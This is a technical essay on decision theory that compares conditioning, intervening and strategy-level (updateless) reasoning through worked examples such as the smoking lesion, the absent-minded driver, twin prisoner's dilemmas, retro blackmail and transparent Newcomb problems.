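A smoke-lover that conditions on its own action values smoking at 10 − 100r, where r is the probability that a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover. Nearly all robots refrain, so a robot that refrains still has about a one-half chance of being a smoke-lover, which makes refraining worth about −50. If smoke-lovers smoked as often as the other robots, r would be 0.5 and smoking would be worth −40, so they would want to smoke more. If they smoked much more often, r would approach 1 and smoking would be worth about −90, so they would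 want to stop. They are indifferent when r = 0.6, which means they smoke k = 1.5 times as often as the others. At an exploration rate of 1%, they smoke 1.5% of the time.

A commenter derived the general formula and checked it by simulation. If smoke-lovers are a fraction n of all robots and n is below 0.9, then k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²). If n is above 0.9, they smoke with a substantial probability that no longer depends on ε, such as about 0.53 when n is 0.95.

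Smoke-lovers who intervene treat their chance of destruction as 0.5 whether or not they smoke. They value smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, so they always smoke and end up with −90. Those who condition end up with almost −100. The hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers in either case, so those who condition give up the pleasure of smoking just to avoid bad news.

Demski added that choosing a strategy in advance doesn't help. The robots observe nothing, so a strategy is just an act, and there is no point of view with less information from which to choose. A commenter replied that a robot might choose a program that can consult its true utilities, in which case every robot might rebuild itself as a causal agent. Demski doubted this. A robot that doesn't love smoking would think its successor might smoke, which it values at −1, so it would prefer to write its own utilities into the successor.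 But that act would reveal its type. The commenter agreed and called the setting "quite confusing".

### A counter-case and a magic sword

Another commenter used the same design to argue against intervening. In this version the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, followed by an illness worth −100 unless the hunter destroys the robot first. Refraining is worth 0 to everyone.

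| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |

A smoke-lover that intervenes on its action is unsure whether the hunter will come, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover that conditions on its action reasons that the other type would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. It therefore values smoking at 10, smokes, and gets the 10.

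A third commenter defended the causal robot by changing the story. A magic sword gives a good person 10 and afflicts an evil person with permanent itching, a loss of 100. People don't know whether they are good or evil. A good person in a society where half the people are evil faces the same −40, so leaving the sword alone looks sensible. Feeling a warm glow when imagining wielding the sword could be evidence of being good, but the problem rules out such a glow.

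The sword makes the causal robot's caution understandable, but smoke-lovers who condition still do better in the counter-case. The most useful diagnosis came from the commenter who devised the case. He pointed out that these robots calculate the probability of being one type while using the utilities of the other, so an act gives them what he called "back-handed" information about themselves. This is a flaw in their design, and whether the information helps or harms them depends on the payoffs.

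Demski tried to get both cases right with a quantity he called gain. To evaluate an act, the agent conditions on it, then asks how much worse it would do if an intervention made it do the opposite:

Gain(a) = E[U | a] − E[U | a, do(not a)].

In the original case, smoking gains 10 and refraining loses 10. Applied to the gene example, the formula gives −74 for dancing and +26 for refusing, which agrees with intervening. The formula fails in the counter-case. If smoke-lovers refrain, a robot that refrains has about a one-half chance of being a smoke-lover, so refraining gains 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40, more than the 10 from smoking. When the commenter pointed this out, Demski conceded that gain achieved less than he had thought.

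Both cases become easy if the strategy can take the robot's type as an input. "Smoke if you love smoking, otherwise refrain" gives smoke-lovers −90 instead of −100 in the first case and 10 instead of 0 in the second. This fits an idea Demski mentions in the post, that an agent able to condition on everything that goes into its decision would choose the same way under either theory. Real agents can't do this, and on this view causal decision theory compensates by cutting the correlations that the missing knowledge would have removed. The gene example fits this view, since an agent that knows whether it has the gene refuses to dance on either calculation. The counter-case doesn't fit, because intervening there cuts a useful correlation.

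### Conditioning as a substitute

MacDermott and colleagues judge conditioning on the strategy "probably an adequate substitute" for functional decision theory, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Conditioning also requires the agent to know less. It needs only probabilities that one could estimate by watching similar agents, whereas a model for updateless CDT would require an experiment that assigned strategies to agents at random.

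One attempt to find a cleaner disagreement supports them. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* described a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is one half, but the agent can first run a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and moves the chance to 1% or 99%. Running the calculation and going only if the chance is 99% is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5. The commenter argued that an agent that conditions could not settle on always running the calculation, because going would then be evidence that the chance was 99%, and going without the calculation would look worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The commenter expected such an agent to usually run the calculation but sometimes go without it. Demski answered that the agent also conditions on not having run the calculation, so it can no longer infer a 99% chance from going.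 The commenter then largely gave up the example.

The same commenter proposed more generally that conditioning and intervening must agree if an agent has access to its internal states just before it decides and those states are the only direct causes of its decision. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, since nobody has a good account of what causal graphs look like when they include facts about computation.

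Demski moved towards conditioning. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims he can construct bets guaranteed to lose money for any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. The gene example suggests how such a loss might arise. A ticket that pays 100 if there is money, and is void unless the agent dances, is worth 74 when priced by conditioning and 50 when priced by intervening. An agent that bought at the first price and later sold at the second would lose 24 whenever it danced. An agent that sticks to the strategy of refusing never dances, so its tickets are always void. In the same post, however, Demski calls it a real and concerning problem that agents who condition do "silly things" in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

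MacDermott and colleagues compare conditioning on a strategy with functional decision theory, so it is not a substitute for updateless CDT even if every smoking case is ill-posed. Their results include a case, with no gene or self-ignorance, in which conditioning on a strategy and the causal theory recommend different acts. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, against a twin with identical source code. The code is a common cause of the two players' strategies. Conditioning on a strategy of cooperating makes the twin's cooperation certain, so the agent cooperates. Intervening on the physical result of compiling the agent's own code does not change the twin's strategy, so the agent defects. Many people who would intervene in the gene example want to condition here, reasoning that the twin runs the same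 decision procedure and so its act also follows the agent's strategy.

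## Which decisions count as following the strategy

Whether an updateless causal agent cooperates with its twin depends on whether the agent's strategy controls the twin's decision. Every method that changes a causal model raises this kind of question, because its user must specify which of the model's tables belong to the agent.

### Labelling the agent's decisions

A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* proposed a causal model, admitted that the process for picking out the agent's nodes was magic, and noticed that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on which nodes it picks. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent. The model then contains a simulated act and a real act, each with its own table. If only the real act is labelled as the agent's, rule replacement does not change the simulated act. The chance of the million stays at its prior value, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.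 If both acts are labelled, the strategy goes into both tables, the prediction follows the strategy, and the agent takes one box. The agent also takes one box when the boxes are transparent, because the strategy determines what the simulated agent does on seeing a full box.

Adding a strategy variable S doesn't settle which decisions count as following the strategy. Setting S in a graph where it has an arrow to each of two acts gives the same numbers as putting the strategy into the tables of both acts. The modeller still has to choose which acts get an arrow from S, instead of choosing labels.

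Garrabrant's worry that the agent would have to locate all its copies is serious. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Even a perfect search for copies would miss a predictor who uses a rough model of the agent, or an opponent who does whatever the agent does 80% of the time. The opposite error is also harmful, because an agent that wrongly labels a stranger's decision as its own will expect the stranger to cooperate whenever the agent does.

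### Two junctions that look alike

Labelling is easier to study when the copies are one person at different times. In the absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, someone drives home along a road with two junctions. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and at the second, the driver doesn't remember passing the first.

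The driver sees the same thing at both junctions, so a strategy has a single entry that applies to both. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Continuing once and then leaving would be worth 4, but no function of what the driver sees prescribes it. Spohn's rule of searching the room that contains his glasses is ruled out for the same reason.

The driver can do better by randomising. If it continues with probability p at each junction, its expected utility is

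EU(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The expected utility there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, a third more than the driver gets by always continuing.

Randomising never beat the better definite strategy in Newcomb's problem, because the expected payoff there was a straight line in the probability of one-boxing. Here the same rule goes into two tables on one route, so the expected payoff includes a p² term and is a curve. The two random choices have to be independent. If a driver tosses one coin before setting off and obeys it at both junctions, he either leaves at the first or drives past both, and his expected payoff is p, which is at most 1. So "continue with probability 2/3" has to be a value of S in its own right, because a two-thirds chance that S is "always continue" is a different arrangement with a lower expected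 payoff.

Labelling only one of the junctions gives advice that the driver can't follow, because the driver can't tell the junctions apart. Let r be the driver's prior probability of continuing at the junction without a label. If only the early junction has a label, continuing is worth 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r and leaving is worth 0, so the driver should continue. If only the late junction has a label, continuing is worth r and leaving is worth 4r, so the driver should leave.

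### Deciding at the junction

There is another way to reach 2/3, which doesn't involve evaluating whole strategies. Consider a causal reasoner who has arrived at a junction and intervenes only on its present act. It expects to continue with probability p at any other junction. If this is the early junction, continuing gains 4 − 3p over leaving. If it is the late one, continuing loses 3. Every journey reaches the early junction and a fraction p of journeys reach the late one, so weighting each junction by how often the driver reaches it gives

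1 · (4 − 3p) + p · (−3) = 4 − 6p.

This is the slope of the curve for whole strategies. A driver who expects to continue less than two-thirds of the time would rather continue, and one who expects to continue more often than that would rather leave. The driver is content with their expected behavior only when p = 2/3.

The match occurs because a small increase in p changes the driver's behaviour at both junctions, and for a small enough increase, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects of each change, weighted by how often the driver reaches that junction. So a reasoner who considers one act at a time can still find the point where the curve is flat.

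Dividing the weights by their total, 1 + p, turns them into probabilities. At p = 2/3, the driver is 60% confident of being at the early junction and 40% confident of being at the late one. Continuing gains 2 at the early junction and loses 3 at the late one, so the expected gain (0.6 × 2) and the expected loss (0.4 × 3) are both 1.2.

Beliefs of this kind, about where one is or which of several copies one is, are called self-locating. Weighting by frequency is known as generalised thirding, and it has a rival called halfing. A halfer keeps the prior probability of each complete journey and divides it evenly among the decisions on that journey. Its probability of being at the late junction is therefore p/2, and its gain from continuing is

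(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − 3p/2 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p².

This is zero at p ≈ 0.743, where the strategy's expected utility is about 1.316. The loss is small, but a halfer who planned to continue with probability 2/3 would abandon the plan at the junction. So whether causal reasoning about single acts agrees with the best strategy depends on how the agent divides its belief among its possible locations.

### Recovering the best strategy from self-locating beliefs

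In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how far this agreement extends. They start from the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might itself be the predictor's simulation. If the agent gives this probability 0.5, its expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars. An agent that sets both the simulated and the real act at once gains 999,000 dollars from one-boxing, assuming a perfect simulation. The first figure is half the second because the first agent splits its belief equally between making the simulated decision and making the real one.

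The two figures come from different reasoning, though. An agent that labels both acts believes it controls both the prediction and the choice of boxes, while an agent with self-locating beliefs thinks it controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

The paper covers the general case, in which anything in the environment may vary with the agent's strategy, such as a predictor or a similar agent. A dependence function specifies how each such thing behaves for every strategy the agent might have. A strategy passes the test if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it finds no act with a higher causal expected utility than those it prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that generalised thirding makes every best prior strategy ratifiable when all the other decision-makers are exact copies of the agent.

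Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where the dependence is equivalent to running a fixed number of independent simulations and acting on the results. They prove that a dependence function has this form exactly when it can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. A function with a square root in it does not qualify. A further theorem covers every differentiable dependence function, whether or not anybody is running simulations. In this theorem, the agent weights each decision by how often it occurs and by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's strategy. For functions that are continuous but not differentiable, they construct a series of simulation models with ratifiable strategies that get ever closer to the best ones.

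Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can get this formula by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. With three simulations on each of two occasions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she is 6/7 confident of being a simulation. Three strategies are ratifiable when the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

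| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her prior expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The table includes the best strategy, as the theorem guarantees. It also includes the worst of all Dorothea's strategies, at 0.36, because the curve is flat at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

If the payoffs on the road are changed so that the early exit is worth 1, the late exit 0 and driving past both 2, the best strategy is to continue every time. But a driver who expects always to leave thinks that continuing now would only bring it to the late junction, where it would leave and get 0. It therefore leaves now and gets 1. An updateless agent compares the 1 from always leaving with the 2 from always continuing, and continues. The self-locating approach can justify the best strategy to an agent that already expects to follow it, but may not lead an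 agent to that strategy if it expects to follow a different one.

### Where the recovery fails

Cooper and colleagues report that their results require each decision-maker to randomise independently every time it acts, which is one of the paper's two essential assumptions. The driver with the single coin violates it. This driver's best strategy is to continue every time, for an expected utility of 1. But the causal calculation at the junction is the same as before, because intervening on one act doesn't affect the coin that governs the other. The gain from continuing is still 4 − 6p, which is −2 for a driver who expects always to continue, so the driver rejects the best strategy. The driver would stick to p = 2/3, which now has an expected utility of only 2/3.

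The other assumption is continuity. According to the paper, there are cases with sudden jumps in which no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always lets a causal reasoner follow the best prior strategy. Consider a predictor that puts a prize M in the opaque box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least one half, while the transparent box holds k. The best strategy is to one-box with probability exactly one half, which is worth M + k/2, as long as k is less than 2M. A causal reasoner will randomise only if it finds the two acts equally good. Let c be its probability of being the predictor's simulation, and let t be the effect that one-boxing there would have on the chance of a full box. The acts are equally good only if

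c · t · M = (1 − c) · k.

Doubling k leaves the best strategy where it was but upsets this equation. The agent could restore the balance by changing c, but the authors require that beliefs about one's location not depend on the payoffs, and it would be odd if they did. (The equation holds for every k only if the agent is certain that it is the simulation and that its act there makes no difference.)

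The theorems recover the prior expected utility conditional on the strategy, which is what updateless EDT maximises and can differ from what updateless CDT maximises. The paper notes that if a predictor only reads the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any later time would still take both boxes, whereas conditioning on the strategy favours taking one. In such cases, the self-locating beliefs reproduce the evidential answer that a causal theorist wanted to avoid. If the predictor instead responds to the strategy itself, conditioning and intervening on the strategy give the same expected utility, so the results also apply to updateless CDT.

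### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein use a simpler version of the game between twins. Two identical deterministic agents each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. An agent that intervenes on its own act does not change q, so cooperating has expected utility 2q and defecting has expected utility 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. Neither agent observes anything before acting, so choosing from the prior makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is true of any game in which the players make a single decision without observations.

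The meaning of the strategy variable can make a difference. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two readings of an intervention on it. On the physical reading, the intervention changes only the result of compiling the code on the agent's own machine, so the twin's strategy stays the same and defecting is still better by 1. On the logical reading, the intervention changes how that source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The twin's strategy therefore changes too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

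Functional decision theory uses the logical reading. The argument for it is that the physical calculation relies on outcomes that can't occur. The figure of 3 for defecting against a cooperator requires two identical programs to give different outputs on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent comparing its options should hold logical links fixed as well as causal ones. On this view, choosing an act means choosing the output of a function, which is the same in both machines.

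A causal theorist can reply that every intervention describes something that doesn't happen. Forcing a barometer to a low reading on a fine day breaks the usual link between barometers and the weather, and nobody thinks that makes the calculation worthless. The twins' agreement is the same sort of link, with source code rather than air pressure as the common cause. If someone reprogrammed one machine after the copying, the other would carry on as before, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that this person should program the machine to defect. So the physical calculation correctly gives the result of changing one machine. The dispute is over whether an agent deciding what to do is in the position of someone who can change one machine, which the arithmetic can't settle.

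The logical reading also applies when the opponent is an imperfect twin. If the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability a and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating has an expected utility of 2a and defecting has one of a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − 2a. Cooperating is better when a is above 0.75. At a = 0.8, cooperating yields 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4. The graph for this case has arrows to the opponent from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. To draw it, the modeller has to find any exact copies of the algorithm and also specify how the algorithm affects a program that only tends to agree with it.

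### Copies with different histories

MacDermott and colleagues classify updateless CDT as defecting against the twin because they place the strategy variable after compilation. Barnett proposes that the variable stand for the earliest system that implements the decision procedure, which is the source file if both agents come from one file. Intervening on the file is an ordinary physical intervention that changes both agents, so the causal agent cooperates.

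This makes the right choice depend on how the copies came about. Barnett describes two ways twins might arise. In the first, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build an agent that runs it. The strategy variable then stands for the writing on the whiteboard and has an arrow to both agents. In the second, the professor writes only an instruction to design an agent using one's favourite decision theory, and the students, working separately, happen to produce the same algorithm. Because the whiteboard doesn't contain that algorithm, the variable stands for one student's design, which has no influence on the other's.

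An agent following this theory cooperates with the twin from the shared algorithm and defects against the twin from the separate design, even though the two opponents may be running identical code. Barnett takes this as a sign that the usual description of the twins is incomplete. A modeller needs to know what makes one agent a copy of the other, and the whiteboard provides this information in only one of the two stories.

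This point has some merit, because if the students could easily have preferred different theories, an agent has less reason to treat the other's design as following its own. But the usual problem stipulates that the agent is certain the programs are identical. Given that certainty, it is hard to see why the agent should care who wrote on what, since the possible results are the same in both stories. Functional decision theory gives the same advice in both, which counts in favor of the logical reading.

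### Blackmail with an old copy of the code

The dispute over the researcher with the virus, a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, comes from the same choice of variable. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code when the agent gets the chance to modify itself to always refuse to pay.

They devised the case to show that choosing strategies is not enough to repair CDT. If an agent's code leaks after it has chosen its strategy, the strategy can deter a blackmailer, so an updateless causal agent refuses to pay. They argue that an ordinary causal agent able to rewrite itself at some time t would adopt a rule of this sort, committing itself to whatever plan has the best effects from t onwards.

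The twins show the limitation of such a rule. An agent that can rewrite itself just before someone copies it will choose to cooperate, because the change will pass to the copy. An agent that can do so only just after the copying will leave itself as it is and defect, because it regards the copy's decision as separate. Anyone who holds an old version of the agent's code can exploit this by setting up a problem that began before t, as the researcher with the virus does. In the original version of that case, where the sums are in millions, an agent certain that the threat would come might even spend $49 million to avoid being modified, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying.

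Barnett accepts this account of ordinary CDT but places the strategy variable at the original source code, and therefore holds that a strategy of refusing deters the researcher. The thesis adds that the opposing argument is incoherent because it assumes both that the agent's decision is visible in the original code and that the agent has no influence over that code.

That charge seems too strong. A symptom can be evidence of a disease without influencing it, and the do-operator exists to distinguish evidence from causal influence. An agent that intervenes on its present state cuts the arrow from the old code to that state and leaves the copy unchanged, so the calculation is not contradictory. Barnett does establish that the verdict on updateless CDT depends on where the strategy variable is placed, and that a causal theorist is free to place it at the source code. That placement is natural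 for an agent that is supposed to choose its strategy before observing anything.

This freedom has a limit. Suppose the researcher never had the agent's code, independently wrote an equivalent program, and predicts the agent by running it. The agent's source code is then not a cause of the prediction, just as one student's design was not a cause of the other's.

| Situation | Setting the agent's present state | Setting the original source code | Setting the output of the decision function |
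|---|---|---|---|
| Twins built from one algorithm | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Twins designed separately | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Blackmailer with a copy of the code | stay willing to pay | refuse | refuse |
| Blackmailer with an independent reconstruction | stay willing to pay | stay willing to pay | refuse |

A defender of the middle column can accept the last row. If two programs agree only because two people reasoned alike, then changing one program would leave the other unchanged, and refusing would not deter anyone. A functional decision theorist will answer that one program's output cannot change without the other's while both compute the same function. To quantify that answer, the theorist needs the probability of everything else, supposing the function has an output it does not in fact have.

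## Where the probabilities given a strategy come from

A milder version of this need arises in every model with a strategy variable. The modeller has to supply the probability of a full box or a cooperating twin for each strategy, including strategies the agent will never adopt. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski called this "just cheating". He argued that filling in those probabilities requires already knowing how to suppose that the agent follows a strategy, which was the original question. He suspected that this simple trick had kept people from noticing that updateless decision theory lacked a definition.

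The charge is fair against anyone who hopes to use only a probability distribution over what the agent sees and does, as the benefactor's version of the happy dance showed. But even ordinary CDT needs a causal graph as well as a distribution, and few people regard do(A = a) as cheating, because an experiment can in principle show what an act causes. The charge is much weaker if an experiment can also show what a strategy causes.

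### Assigning strategies at random

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment for learning the effects of acts. The experimenter finds agents similar enough to the one deciding, randomly assigns each one an act in the same decision problem, and records what they observe and what utility they receive. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns strategies instead of acts. Random assignment shares no cause with the agents' genes or circumstances, so the average utility of the agents assigned strategy s estimates E[U | do(S = s)].

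This procedure isn't circular, since the experimenter only has to install strategies and count results. Because the experimenter installed the agent's strategy, they also know what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise. Someone who only watches an agent receive no money doesn't learn whether it would have danced.

The table shows what the experiment would find in the happy dance problem, depending on what determines the money. The middle column gives averages for agents that acquired their strategies naturally, assuming someone could inspect their code.

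| What determines the money | Natural dancers and refusers | Assigned dancers and refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 450 and 500 | 450 and 500 |
| A gene that also influences the strategy | 666 and 260 | 450 and 500 |
| A benefactor who examines agents after the assignment | 720 and 200 | 720 and 200 |
| A benefactor who examined agents before the assignment | 720 and 200 | 450 and 500 |

In the second and third rows, the experiment works as intended, removing the gene's influence on the strategy while keeping the strategy's influence on the benefactor. But the experiment can also mislead, as in the last row. The benefactor there also responds to strategies, but the experimenter changed them too late to affect the forecast, so half of each group still gets the money and refusing looks better.

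### What the predictor has to notice

MacDermott and colleagues require an experimenter who assigns acts to stand outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assigned act. They state no such condition for assigning strategies, and it would not work there, because a predictor that can't detect the strategy will fill the box equally often whichever one is assigned. Taking both boxes would then come out ahead in transparent Newcomb, which is the same mistaken ranking that rule replacement gives.

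The predictor must instead respond to an assigned strategy just as it would to the same strategy in an agent that had always had it. Otherwise, the experiment can also show an effect that ordinary agents' strategies don't have. Suppose a predictor normally bases its forecasts only on a gene, but gets hold of the experimenter's list of assignments. It will then forecast the assigned agents accurately, and one-boxing will seem to cause a full box.

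Comparing the predictor's accuracy on assigned and unassigned agents helps only a little. A predictor that reads genes in one group and the stolen list in the other could be equally accurate about both. If it is less accurate about the assigned agents, it may never have responded to strategies, or the experimenter may have installed the strategies after the predictor examined the agents. Telling these apart requires knowing how the predictor works and which physical change counts as a change of strategy. So the experiment can be used to answer the charge of circularity only if someone has already settled where the strategy variable belongs.

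An agent that chooses its strategy before observing anything faces a further difficulty, because experimental results are observations and its designer would have to put them into its prior. An agent that is updateless only about the problem at hand can run the experiment first.

No comparable experiment exists for functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can expect 7336 on the other. If an experimenter tampered with one calculator to make it show 7337, the other would still show 7336. But the theory requires the effect of changing the sum itself, which nobody can do. Altering both calculators wouldn't help, because the experimenter would have decided in advance which machines depend on the sum, and the experiment was supposed to discover that.

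MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of logical interventions. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree. Their theory assumes that the agent already has the right graph, and they describe learning such graphs from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory.

### Strategies the agent is sure it won't follow

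Random assignment has another advantage, which is that every strategy gets some agents. An agent's own beliefs may give a strategy no probability at all. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which has no value when P(A) is zero. An agent certain of its own strategy therefore can't condition on any other. The version of EDT in *Functional Decision Theory* simply leaves out acts of probability zero, so an agent certain to take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill has only one option to consider, and takes the $1.

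A similar restriction can also save an evidential agent from a mistake. In XOR blackmail, an agent that is certain it will refuse cannot evaluate paying, so it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing Joyce, point out that EDT deserves little credit for this if someone else had to find the best act and convince the agent that it would perform it.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be wrong. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would have done, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose the agent expects to take the $1 unless a ray hits it. Given that it takes the $100, a ray must have hit it, so taking the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Taking the $1 is worth $1, so the agent takes the $1, as it expected to.

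A strategy variable changes the problem, because the ray alters the act and leaves the strategy alone. Let ε be the chance of a ray. The strategy of taking the $100 is worth

(1 − ε) · 100 + ε · (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099ε,

and the strategy of taking the $1 is worth

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901ε.

At ε = 0.001 these come to about 98.90 and 0.10. Conditioning on the strategy gives the same figures if the agent gives each strategy some probability and thinks rays strike equally often under both. But if the agent can acquire the better strategy only if a ray rewrites its code, conditioning on that strategy gives it a value of −900 again. If the agent is certain it has the worse strategy, conditioning leaves the value of the better one undefined.

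Intervening avoids both results. The operation do(S = s) deletes the table that gives the probabilities of the strategies, so it makes no difference whether s had probability 0.9, 0.001 or zero. The other tables still need a row for s, such as the chance of a full box given a strategy that no agent has ever followed. A causal model contains that row by definition, but somebody had to put it there. (Some philosophers treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can exist even for events of probability zero. That makes conditioning possible, but it leaves the same blank row to fill in.)

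### Supposing that a program returns something else

If the strategy variable is physical, filling in that row at least makes sense, because a different program could have been on the agent's machine, and an experimenter could put one there. It is much harder to say what the row means if we suppose that this same program returns something other than what it actually returns.

Soares and Fallenstein examine a procedure that tries to do without a graph. It treats the agent and its environment as two programs, A and E, and considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a strategy π such that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove

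if A returns π, then E returns this outcome.

The procedure picks the first strategy for which it finds a proof. Nobody has to locate the agent's copies, because any proof about the environment must account for them. In retro blackmail, the researcher's copy of A refuses whenever A does, so it follows from the axioms that refusing leads to no loss. The procedure therefore recommends refusing.

The material conditional also causes a problem here, because a false assumption implies everything. Suppose A is a program that always returns "low", and that the payoff is 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". The axioms prove that A doesn't return "medium", so they also prove that if A returns "medium", the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore name "medium" as the best strategy. The axioms prove the same conditional for every other strategy the program doesn't follow.

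The fault doesn't arise when A is the procedure itself. If the procedure picked a strategy that the axioms prove it doesn't return, it would return that strategy, which is impossible if the axioms are consistent. Soares and Fallenstein don't regard this as a solution. The procedure still evaluates other programs incorrectly, and it works only when the outcome of a strategy is provable, which excludes most environments that involve chance.

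When the environment involves chance, the natural step is to calculate expected utility conditional on A returning π. This conditional expectation is undefined for anyone who has worked through the program and found that A returns something else, because they give A returning π probability zero. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can give that supposition some probability, just as the agent in the cosmic ray problem allowed for a ray. But the supposition may then be correlated with irrelevant facts, which causes the same trouble as before.

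An intervention requires no such probability, but it does require specifying what else changes. If one program violates arithmetic by returning the wrong answer, it is unclear which other programs change with it, or which laws of logic still hold. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that these questions are meaningful. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, and acknowledges that it has no general way to define the operation.

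Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests replacing the impossible supposition with a contingent one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is close to what Barnett's strategy variable represents. This supposition has none of these logical problems, because an experimenter could make it true of an agent. But on a causal reading, it no longer connects an agent with a twin that someone else designed separately.

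### Strategies that falsify the prediction

A decision problem's description can also fail to determine a strategy's value for a much simpler reason, as in the version of transparent Newcomb where the predictor forecasts the act itself rather than the agent's response to a full box. If the predictor is perfect, we can test each strategy by supposing each prediction in turn and checking whether the agent fulfils it.

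| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Prediction "one box" | Prediction "both boxes" | Payoff when the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | right | wrong | 1,000,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | wrong | right | 1,000 |
| one box | both boxes | right | right | 1,000,000 or 1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | wrong | wrong | none |

The last strategy falsifies every prediction. Under the third strategy, whatever the predictor predicts comes true, and the agent could end up with either amount. Requiring the prediction to match the act therefore does not determine the third strategy's value either.

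Weakening the predictor to 99% accuracy doesn't help, since it would still be right every time about an agent with the third strategy. MacDermott and colleagues note that the problem arises even for a purely statistical claim. For some strategies, it is false that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of those where it takes both.

Their solution is to let the prediction depend on the strategy, which removes the loop from the graph. The model then has one probability table for the prediction given the strategy and another for the act given the strategy and what the agent sees. Any two such tables are compatible, because multiplying them always produces probabilities that sum to one. If the predictor perfectly forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the four strategies in the table are worth 1,000,000, 1,000, 1,000,000 and 0, in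 that order.

Meacham's alternative of forbidding the awkward strategies is less attractive because an experimenter could install the last strategy in an agent and bring the agent to the boxes. The second box would be either full or empty, and the predictor would be wrong about the act. The predictor's accuracy follows from the tables, and a modeller who stipulates it for every strategy may require tables that cannot exist.

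### Ranking theories by their effects

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026) goes further and considers assigning whole decision theories. It takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get a population to adopt a single theory d, perhaps through education, and ranks theories by E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone's theory were set to d. This makes the comparison explicit, which, according to the paper, decision theorists too rarely do.

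Besides EDT and CDT, the paper considers a new theory, personal decision theory. As the paper defines CDT, an agent following it picks the act with the best average effect across the population, while an agent following personal decision theory picks the act it expects to be best for itself. The paper's results rely on two assumptions.

- The agents' beliefs are correct wherever their theory uses them.
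- The theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it performs.

The first theorem, which needs only the first assumption, is that EDT and CDT each assign the same act to everyone. The second theorem, which needs both assumptions, is that CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT. This is because, if a theory matters only through its acts, setting everyone's theory is equivalent to setting everyone's act, and CDT picks the act with the highest average utility. The third theorem is that the personal theory does at least as well as any theory at all.

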